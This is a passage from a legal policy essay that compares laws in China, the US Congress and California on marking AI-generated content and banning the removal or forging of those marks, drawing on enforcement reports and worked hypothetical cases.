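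An experiment published in 2023 suggests that this is a real risk. The computer scientist K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues showed provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made participants doubt deceptive pictures, as intended, but when it was incomplete or invalid, some participants also came to disbelieve honest ones. Signatures on genuine recordings will therefore help most where someone examines them carefully, such as in a newsroom or a court, and where a missing signature does not count against the witness.

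### Comparison with bank reports

The marking mandate, like the duty on banks to report large cash transactions, creates a record of conduct that is nearly always innocent. Legislatures place both duties on companies because companies are easier to supervise than their customers, and the argument against letting anyone opt out applies to both.

The marking duty is milder than the bank-reporting rules in two ways. First, a bank report identifies a customer to the government, whereas a mark stays with the picture and usually identifies only a machine. Second, structuring is a felony, whereas companies that breach the European and Californian marking duties face fines.

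But bank reports do more for detection than marks on AI content do. A drug dealer who wants to deposit cash must use a bank, and every bank must report, whereas a deceiver can use a program at home that sends no reports. Structuring also tends to attract attention, while an unmarked picture does not stand out because almost all photographs are unmarked. Evading the marking mandate will therefore not give investigators the extra leads that structuring does, at least until most genuine recordings carry marks too.

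### How the mandate fares on the six questions

The direct harms these laws aim to prevent vary greatly in severity. A cloned voice can cost a pensioner her savings, and a faked recording can send an innocent person to prison, but the duty to record origin applies equally to a birthday card. A duty this broad is acceptable only because marking one more picture costs almost nothing.

Neither regime requires proof that a provider or a user meant to conceal anything. This would be a serious defect in a rule that threatened users with prison. It matters much less for a duty on companies that resembles other product regulation, where fines without proof of intent are common.

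Nearly all the conduct the duty affects is innocent. In the worked example, 380 of the 400 AI images, or 95%, come from people who deceive nobody. Most of them lose nothing when software adds a signal they cannot see. But the duty may deter people who have reason to fear a unique identifier, and nobody can count the satirical pictures they decide not to make.

The mandate is useful for detecting deception mainly when the deceiver makes no effort to evade it. It works better for tracing the output of well-known systems, since a company that finds its own mark on a fraudulent video can confirm where the video came from. It may also help AI companies keep machine-made material out of their training data and help archives keep accurate records, though neither purpose has much to do with wrongdoing.

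AI companies pay the direct cost of these laws, and the smallest pay the largest share of their income. Dissidents and frightened witnesses face the greatest risk, though they had no part in creating the problem these laws address. A fair law would therefore require more of a company with a billion users than of a student, and would keep identifying details out of the origin record unless the user chose to add them.

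California could narrow its law in both respects without losing much. The EU's version already works without a compulsory unique identifier, and most viewers want to know only whether AI made the picture. The identifier does help investigators link a fraudulent video to an account, so the legislature could let companies encrypt it and require a warrant to read it. Unlike exceptional access, this would not weaken the security of anyone's messages. California could also restore an exemption for non-commercial projects with few users, and withdraw it from any service that advertises unmarked output.

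## Bans on removing AI watermarks and labels

Even if a company marks every picture its AI system makes, investigators can't use a mark that someone later removes. China therefore prohibits maliciously removing such marks. A bill in the US Congress would forbid removal that furthers a deceptive business practice. California considered banning removal tools in 2024 but dropped the idea. From January 2027, it will prohibit large platforms from stripping marks off content their users post.

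The EU requires marks but does not ban their removal. In August 2026 Anthropic announced an invisible watermark for some of the text its Claude models write, to meet its commitments under the EU's AI Act, and developers released removal tools within days. Konrad Kollnig, an assistant professor at Maastricht University, said that neither the Act nor Anthropic's terms of service forbade making or sharing such tools (林, 2026, *人工智慧浮水印攻防戰 繞過工具迅速湧現挑戰AI辨識*). A spokesperson for the European Commission said that AI providers were responsible for making marks that withstand removal attempts.

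### What the four texts forbid

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, protect both visible labels and those hidden in a file's metadata. Under Article 10, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), nobody may "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal a label, or provide tools or services for others to do so. China's earlier rules on synthetic media already barred users from deleting, altering or concealing required labels, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. The word "maliciously" seems to narrow the earlier ban, but the new measures do not define it.

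The U.S. Congress' *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), or COPIED Act, would bar individuals from knowingly removing or tampering with provenance data "in furtherance of an unfair or deceptive act or practice" that affects commerce. It would bar platforms with at least $50 million in annual revenue or 25 million monthly users from removing the data for any reason except research into their own security. The bill has not left committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1396 (119th) Bill Overview* (2025).

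California's AB 3211 would have banned tools for removing watermarks from AI content, but would not have penalized individuals for removing them. The draft under consideration in June 2024 covered any tool "designed to remove watermarks", with penalties of up to $1 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill's last version, California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), dated from late August. It banned only tools whose primary purpose was to remove watermarks in a way likely to deceive consumers about where the content came from, and it lowered the maximum penalty to $100,000. The bill went to the inactive file on 31 August and never became law.

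A year later, California regulated platforms instead. The law, recorded in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that meets recognised standards from content that users upload or the platforms distribute. The governor signed an amendment on 30 September 2026 that extends the ban to content that users download, as the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) shows.

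| | China's measures | COPIED Act | AB 3211 | California's platform duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since September 2025 | Bill in committee | Failed in 2024 | Starts in January 2027 |
| Who is bound | Everyone | Everyone, with a stricter rule for large platforms | Providers and distributors of software and online services | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users |
| Forbidden act | Deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing a label | Removing, altering, tampering with or disabling provenance data | Offering a removal tool | Stripping provenance data or a digital signature |
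| Intent | Malice | For individuals, knowledge and a link to commercial deception; for platforms, none | None, though intent or gross negligence raises the penalty | Knowledge |
| Tool ban | Tools and services for malicious removal | None | Tools made mainly for removal, in a manner likely to deceive | None |
| Exemptions | None for research or privacy | Platforms' research into their own security | None for research | Data that does not follow a recognised standard; anything technically infeasible |
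| Penalty | Left to other laws | Federal Trade Commission penalties; lawsuits by states and copyright owners | Up to $100,000 per violation, or $25,000 without intent or gross negligence | $5,000 per violation |

Chinese law also lets users ask an AI company for content without the visible label. The company may agree if it has explained the user's duties and keeps a log for at least six months. This suits a designer who wants a clean picture for a poster, but not someone who is afraid of being logged.

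### Enforcement so far

Only China's ban is in force, and its regulators have mostly punished failures to label AI content. In February 2026 they announced action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action the authorities had disclosed since the labelling rules began. In April they punished three platforms for labelling failures, with measures including warnings and orders to fix the problem (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

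Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports much larger totals, at 5.61 million items and more than 49,000 accounts. But these come from a campaign against all kinds of AI misuse, and the regulator's published examples concern impersonation, sexual material and harm to minors. No announced case appears to involve removing a mark or selling a tool to do so.

Sellers of these tools operate openly. 尹 (2026), in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, found dozens of them on second-hand trading sites in June, mostly charging 1 to 10 yuan (roughly $0.14 to $1.40). Chen Qiugu, a lawyer in Shenzhen, told the newspaper that the sellers directly violate Article 10. The penalties they face are less clear because the measures leave those to other laws. Experts quoted in Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) wanted the government to specify them. Some platforms have acted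 on their own. RedNote, a Chinese social network, has threatened severe penalties for tutorials on removing labels, according to TMTPost (2026).

Enforcement has also hurt at least one person whose writing did not need a label. Tang posted his own writing on a Chinese platform, whose software judged it to be unlabelled AI text. The platform hid the post and barred him from posting. When he sued, it argued that its detection method was a technical secret that it did not have to explain. 费 (2026) reports in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* that the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Tang. The judges thought it unrealistic to ask for drafts of a text written on the spot, and held that the platform, which controlled the whole process, had to give a reasonable explanation. It had not, so they ordered it to restore the post and delete the violation from its records.

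Tang had not removed any mark. But when the law requires platforms to look for unmarked AI content, as China's does, they have to guess, and they cannot tell an honest writer from someone who has successfully removed a watermark.

### Four people who remove a mark

A fraudster generates pictures of a holiday flat that does not exist, removes the AI marks and collects deposits. A photographer uses an AI tool to repair a patch of sky, and her editing software drops the mark when she saves the file. A dissident films police beating a protester, uses AI to replace a witness's face, and deletes the data that could link the file to her. A researcher removes a company's watermark to test how robust it is, then publishes her code so that others can check the result.

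| | China's measures | COPIED Act | AB 3211 | California's platform duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Photographer | Probably not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Dissident | At risk | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Researcher | At risk, especially for publishing | Not liable | At risk for publishing | Not liable |

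The fraudster has committed fraud under all four regimes, regardless of what happened to the marks. Both Californian texts leave his punishment to ordinary criminal law and are meant to make his deception harder, either by keeping removal tools off the market or by requiring platforms to preserve any mark he hasn't removed.

The photographer is safe almost everywhere because she did not mean to remove anything. In China, though, she must also declare AI-generated content when she posts it, so she could break the law by not disclosing the AI-generated sky, even though she is not to blame for the missing mark. The COPIED Act would shift the risk to the platform. A large social network that dropped the data while shrinking her picture would be liable even if it did so unintentionally, and she could sue for compensation if the data was attached to her own copyrighted work.

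The dissident's legal position in China depends on what "maliciously" means and who decides. Hidden labels there must include the AI company's name or code and a reference number for the content. She deletes the number because it might lead the police to her, and an official whose colleagues appear in the video could easily call that malicious. If she posted the original recording without using AI, Article 10 would not apply, because it protects only labels on AI-generated content.

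American law would let the dissident delete the data herself, but she might not be able to rely on a platform to do it for her. The COPIED Act contains no privacy exception, so a large platform that removed provenance data to protect its users would break the law. California's more careful ban covers "system provenance data", which by definition cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. However, the ban also covers digital signatures, which California's act defines as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the information. The amended law excuses platforms from keeping or displaying personal information, but this applies to their duties to detect and show provenance data, not to the ban on stripping it. A platform that removed a signature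 containing the dissident's name could therefore be in breach. This looks like a drafting mistake that the legislature could fix in one line.

A researcher can test a watermark in private with little legal risk. Publishing her code is riskier because other people may use it to deceive. China forbids providing tools for malicious removal, but its measures leave unclear whether the provider must also have malicious intent. Under AB 3211, she would have had to argue that the primary purpose of her program was testing, even though all it does is remove watermarks. The bill would have required AI companies to test their own marks and give accredited universities a summary on request, but a company could have refused if disclosure would weaken the marks. It would not have protected outsiders who ran their own tests.

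### The argument for a ban

Watermarks and labels cannot help anyone if people are free to remove them. Chinese AI companies labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months of the labelling rules, according to Xinhua, but a 10-yuan program can remove the label from any item that somebody wants to misuse. The ban on splitting bank deposits rests on the same argument.

Reporters working with 尹 showed that a deceiver can avoid AI labels for little money. They generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them for an invented brand, and the platforms labelled the pictures as AI-made within ten minutes. The reporters then ran the same pictures through removal tools they had bought and posted them again, and no labels appeared. Within days the account had several new followers, and somebody asked how to buy the earrings.

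Watermarks and labels can also speed up investigations. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told Xinhua that in one cross-border case involving AI-generated fake news, hidden labels helped cut the time needed to trace who was responsible from an average of 72 hours to 12. One case is weak evidence, but bans on removal are meant to protect this kind of benefit.

Supporters can add that people often have no honest reason to remove a watermark or label. The sellers in China promise that a picture will pass a platform's checks, which matters only to someone who wants other people to think it is not AI-made. In this respect the tools are more like a kit for filing serial numbers off guns than an ordinary photo editor. The comparison fits how these sellers advertise, but their customers may have harmless reasons for hiding the use of AI.

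### The arguments against

Hiding the use of AI is usually not wrong. Shortly before the labelling rules took effect, Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video of himself with a new Maybach luxury car. Friends congratulated him, and some asked for loans. The video was deceptive, but the police hardly need to trace it.

Much marked content isn't deceptive. Some of Claude's users cancelled their subscriptions because they feared that the watermark would appear in text they had written themselves and only asked Claude to proofread, translate or summarise. Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur who released one of the removal tools, said that he supported attribution but that watermarks treat authorship as all or nothing, according to IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026). Anthropic replied in a blog post that its watermark was not meant to establish who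 wrote a text. That limit is sensible, but it won't help a student who only had Claude proofread her essay and whose teacher takes the mark as proof of cheating. She has an innocent reason to remove it, unless her school forbids AI proofreading.

People also remove marks without knowing it. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* pointed out that someone who edits AI-written text cannot tell which words carry the watermark and may easily remove it by accident. The California committee noted that common software strips watermarks from pictures. A ban without an intent requirement would therefore make many people lawbreakers just for editing a file.

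A serious offender can use a system that never adds marks, and a determined person can defeat the marks that exist today. A severe penalty for removal might even make matters worse, as *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* argues about concealment in general. Someone who generates a fake on a well-known service and then strips the mark may still have left an account name and a payment record with the company. If the penalty persuades him to run an unmarked program at home instead, investigators lose those records as well as the mark.

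A ban on tools would not stop skilled people from getting them. Meyer says he built the first version of his in about five hours, and more than 14,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had soon bookmarked it. The ban would do more to stop careless or lazy deceivers, who buy a program for a few yuan because it is easy to find. How much it would help depends on how many such people there are, which nobody knows.

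The harm to research is easier to foresee. Claims that a watermark is robust deserve little trust until outsiders have tried to remove it, and Edward Felten's dispute with the music industry showed that the threat of a lawsuit can delay publication even if the industry never sues. Most people who rely on watermarks, such as newspaper editors and judges, cannot test them. If only the companies that sell AI systems can test them without legal risk, everyone else has to trust those companies' claims. An American court might also treat published code as speech, and would then ask, as in *O'Brien*, whether the ban furthers an important government interest and restricts no more expression than necessary.

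### Which older rule fits best

The gun law, the simplest model, forbids people to possess a gun they know is missing its serial number, no matter who removed it or why. A similar rule for AI content would punish anyone who knowingly kept a picture that had lost its mark. This would fit poorly because honest people lose marks from pictures all the time. A filed-down patch of metal also shows that a gun once had a number, but a picture that has lost its watermark may look exactly like one that never had one.

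The law on evidence tampering fits a smaller group well. If an advertiser learns that a federal agency is investigating his fake endorsements and strips the AI marks from them to mislead it, he has altered a record to impede an investigation. Section 1519 probably covers him already, so a new offence is unnecessary. But the fraudster with the holiday flat removes his marks to fool customers and may not be thinking about investigators.

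Copyright law comes closest, because section 1202(b) requires both a deliberate removal and some awareness that it will help or hide an infringement. The COPIED Act follows the same pattern, with commercial deception in place of infringement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people post AI pictures that have lost their marks. Software dropped the mark for 900, 80 removed it on purpose for harmless reasons, and 20 removed it to cheat somebody. Only the second condition separates the 20 from the 80.

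| What prosecutors must prove | People liable | Share who meant to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| That the mark is gone | 1,000 | 2% |
| That the person removed it on purpose | 100 | 20% |
| That the person removed it on purpose and in order to cheat | 20 | 100% |

The last rule is harder to enforce. If prosecutors could prove a purpose to cheat against only half of the 20, ten cheats would escape this charge. But the law would spare 80 people who had harmed nobody. That tradeoff is worthwhile when the primary wrong is a false advertisement, and prosecutors can still charge fraud if they can show that a victim lost money.

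This invites Moore's objection to proxy crimes, since prosecutors who can prove deception may not need a separate offence of removing marks. They mostly don't need it against a fraudster who has already taken deposits, where the extra charge would only give them more leverage in plea bargaining. The offence is useful earlier, when someone has stripped the marks from a batch of fake endorsements but no customer has paid yet. It could also cover a person who strips marks for a fraudster but takes no other part in the scheme.

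The COPIED Act's link to commerce probably makes it too narrow for this purpose. It would cover the fake flat, but probably not someone who strips the mark from a fabricated recording to get a teacher sacked, if no business is involved. A legislature could instead require that the person acted in order to cause a serious legal wrong, such as fraud, extortion or defamation. It should not cover every intention to mislead, since that would include Wang's Maybach.

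### Putting a false mark on genuine content

Someone can also add an AI mark to an authentic recording so that people will dismiss it. The California committee warned that someone could post authentic content "incorrectly marked as inauthentic" to spread confusion. Conversely, someone can attach a camera's signature to a fake.

Forging an AI mark is a different wrong from removing one because it gives viewers false information instead of leaving them without information. It can also directly harm a particular person. If an official puts an AI mark on the dissident's video, he takes away her credibility and perhaps the protester's only evidence against the police. A ban on forgery therefore belongs with the laws against forged documents and defamation. It doesn't rest mainly on detection, and the objections to obstruction-based rules mostly don't apply to it.

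Accidents are also less of a problem with false marks, because ordinary software often drops marks but seldom adds a false one. The main exception is AI editing software that marks a genuine photograph after a small repair, though the person who made the repair has not lied to anyone. Researchers need to forge marks in tests, and a satirist might forge one as an obvious joke. An offence that required knowledge that the mark was false and a purpose to deceive would not cover any of these people.

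China's text deals with forgery most directly. It forbids maliciously fabricating labels and harming others' lawful rights through improper labelling. *China further regulates AI-generated content*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, translates "fabricate" as "forge". The COPIED Act forbids altering or tampering with provenance data, which covers changing a mark but perhaps not adding a false one to a recording that had none. AB 3211 would have made AI companies test whether people could use their systems to put false marks on content made outside those systems, but it would not have punished people for doing so.

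A Chinese police case shows why a law might punish people for falsely marking genuine recordings as AI-generated, and why such a law is dangerous. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Ministry of Public Security publicised the case of a man in Yangzhou who had falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated, and that a self-driving vehicle had hit a street cleaner. Police said that the people involved in this and the other cases they released, 14 in all, had damaged companies' reputations. Most received administrative penalties. The man made his claim in words rather than with a forged mark, but the harm is similar. Yet people who doubt a video are often sincere, and sometimes right. If the state may punish them for being wrong, few will question a recording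 that the government or a powerful company says is real. Prosecutors should have to prove that the accused knew the recording was genuine.

### Six questions about removing marks

A removal ban might help expose wrongs ranging from extortion to boasting about a car. Unlike the gun law, it therefore cannot be justified by the seriousness of the worst cases. A fine is usually enough punishment for removing a mark, and if someone does so to commit extortion, a court can punish the extortion itself.

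The four texts treat intent very differently. China's "maliciously" could be a strict requirement or almost no requirement, depending on the official who applies it. The COPIED Act is clearest about the intent required of individuals but requires no fault from platforms, which is harsh when routine compression can remove the data. California's text is fairer to platforms because it considers both knowledge and technical feasibility.

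Because accidental removal is so common, that choice almost entirely determines how many innocent acts a ban catches. Even a well-drafted ban may affect people who removed nothing, as Tang discovered. Anyone a platform penalises for a missing mark should get an explanation and a chance to appeal.

These bans probably don't preserve much evidence at present. Removal tools were still on sale in China in June 2026, more than nine months after Article 10 took effect, and offenders elsewhere can use AI systems that don't mark their output. California's duty on platforms may achieve more, because one company's decision to keep provenance data affects millions of files, including those of deceivers who never thought to remove it.

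Platforms will bear most of the burden in California, which is reasonable given their size. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to CalMatters (2026), which is little for a company with millions of users. A ban on individuals removing watermarks and labels most burdens people who have reason to fear being identified, while a ban on removal tools burdens researchers and volunteer programmers without lawyers.

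Narrower rules could keep most of the benefit. Legislatures could punish individuals only for removing a mark in order to commit a serious legal wrong, and sellers only if their tool has little other use and they know that buyers mean to deceive. They could state that accidental loss of a mark, removing identifying data, and good-faith testing, including publishing results and code, are lawful. Platforms could also check more thoroughly. A security specialist told 尹 that the cheap tools in the jewellery test did not remove the watermarks hidden deeper in the pictures. The platforms missed these watermarks because they rely mostly on quick checks, which cost less and do not slow down uploads. Better checks would make cheap removal tools less useful without punishing anyone, an approach Sanchirico recommends for concealment in general.
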